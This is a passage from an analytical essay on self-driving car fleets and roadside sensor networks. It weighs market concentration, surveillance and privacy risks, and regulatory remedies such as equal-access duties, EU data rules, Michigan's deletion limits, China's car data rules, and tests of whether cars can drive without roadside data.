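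Relying on onboard sensors also concentrates power, because few companies can build a driverless fleet. Waymo's crash record covers 271.3 million driverless miles. A newcomer with 100 cars, each driving about 1,000 miles a week as Waymo's do, would need roughly 50 years to match that mileage. More driving helps a company improve its software and maps, which attracts more riders, whose fares pay for more driving.

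Self-driving fleets also record the street, and they do so across whole cities, not just at junctions. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that police had served warrants on Waymo for footage from its cars. A company can also withhold its data from the people who share the road with its cars, as Waymo's competitors do with their mileage.

Self-driving cars are less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests. In *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (2021), the social scientists Chris Tennant and Jack Stilgoe drew on 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others to list what the cars rely on, including maps, other people's behaviour and the upkeep of roads. Some interviewees hoped to overcome these dependencies with more data. Others wanted to simplify the places where the cars drive, as a reserved lane on Interstate 94 would do. If every car depends on something outside it, a city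 has some say in whether the car relies on a company's private map or a public feed.

Public data could help smaller makers most by supplying maps, signal timings and road closures, which only a large fleet can collect for itself. Recordings from roadside sensors could also help. A junction that 20,000 vehicles cross each day produces 7.3 million crossings a year, and from recordings of the near misses a start-up would learn about hazards that its own cars might not meet for years. Researchers already use public recordings from China in this way.

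The effect on competition would probably be modest, though, because a newcomer would still need good onboard sensors, a planner and proof that its cars are safe, and the largest fleets could use the public data too. Unlike roadside networks, several fleets can compete on the same street, and a passenger who distrusts one can take another, or a bus.

### Remedies and what they leave open

Public ownership removes the profit motive for high prices and lets voters hold officials responsible. It does little to limit surveillance, because a government may want the recordings more than a company does. A public owner can also neglect upkeep when budgets are tight, as some Chinese cities have done.

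Open standards let a city replace one supplier's lidar with another's and let any carmaker read the messages. Beijing has drafted one for the link between its city platform and outside services (Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical requirements for information interaction of Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Part 2*). But an open standard doesn't require the owner to give anyone access to the data.

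A duty of equal access would limit the data owner's power by requiring it to serve every fleet on the same terms. The legal scholar Brett Frischmann argues in *Infrastructure* (2012) that society often gains most when everyone can use a shared resource on the same terms, because many of its benefits go to people who never pay for it. For example, a pedestrian benefits when roadside data warns a car in time to avoid them. The duty would have to cover delay as well as price, with independent measurements of how old the data is when it reaches each fleet. An equal fee could still be too high for a small company, so the simplest solution for signal and closure data is to provide it free to everyone.

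A 2022 EU regulation on real-time traffic information requires road authorities and operators to make the digital data they hold, such as speed limits and closures, available to others without discrimination through a national access point. The regulation suits data that a navigation service can fetch and store. It was not designed for the live positions of cyclists, so a European city that built roadside sensors could still decide who received their output.

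The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets the user of a connected product, including a car, obtain the data it generates and pass it to another company, such as an independent garage. This does little to give others access to a robotaxi fleet's data, because the user is normally the company that owns the cars. The Act also forbids the recipient from using the data to develop a competing product.

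Separating the roadside operator from the fleets removes its motive to favour one of them. Railways and electricity grids in many countries follow some version of this rule. Separation doesn't lower the price, since an independent monopolist can overcharge every fleet. It also makes faults harder to find. Baidu, which has both robotaxis and roadside systems, can compare data from the two to find faults in either, while separate companies would need an agreement to exchange that data.

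#### Recording less

A roadside computer can detect a cyclist, broadcast her position and discard the image. Nobody can then search the image for her face or a car's number plate, but the remaining data is not necessarily anonymous. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the mobile-phone records of 1.5 million people and found that knowing where a person had been at four different times was enough to single out 95 per cent of them. One junction records only a few seconds of a journey, but a network that links tracks from hundreds of junctions could record most of it, including the address where it ended.

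Discarding images also makes mistakes harder to investigate. If a car brakes for a pedestrian who was not there, only the recorded images can show whether the roadside detector made the error. A workable compromise is to keep images on the roadside computer for a few minutes, then delete them unless there has been a crash, a hard stop or a reported fault.

Michigan's act requires the operator to destroy personal data within 10 days unless it shows a violation, such as an unpaid fee, and allows the system to produce data only to run the road or enforce its rules. If similar limits had applied in Pflugerville, most of the outside searches would presumably have been unlawful. But deletion does not remove copies that others have already made, and 10 days is long enough to find out where a person works and sleeps. Tolls would also increase the amount of personal data collected. MDOT says the project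 will collect no personal data, but a system that fines people for not paying has to identify their cars, and the act presumes that the registered owner was driving.

China's rules restrict companies more than they restrict the state. Its 2021 personal information law allows cameras in public places only where public security requires them, and forbids other uses of the images without each person's consent. The public security exception is broad. Car data rules from the same year class some traffic data and footage of a car's surroundings as "important", so companies must store it in China and pass a security review before exporting it. Hainan has begun a pilot scheme for such exports. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the industry ministry approved a standard in November 2026 for processing roadside traffic data and testing whether identifying details have been removed.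 Cities can ignore the standard because it is only recommended.

Strict privacy rules can conflict with the other aims, as they did with crash research in New York's connected-vehicle pilot. Deleting all recordings quickly would also deprive small makers of data that might help them compete. A city could publish a limited set of recordings, with faces and plates blurred and the tracks cut off at the edge of each junction.

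#### Keeping the option to refuse

If cars can drive safely without the roadside data service, the data owner's power is limited more than it would be by any rule about prices. The owner cannot charge more than the data is worth, a fleet that it cuts off keeps running, and a city can switch the sensors off during a dispute. Regulators can test whether cars have this ability by disconnecting them from the service and checking that they still drive safely.

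They would have to repeat the test after software updates, because a small change to the planner can make a car dependent on roadside data. The test also doesn't protect people outside the car. The sensors record pedestrians whether or not passing cars need the data, so pedestrians still need limits on what the sensors keep and who may search it.
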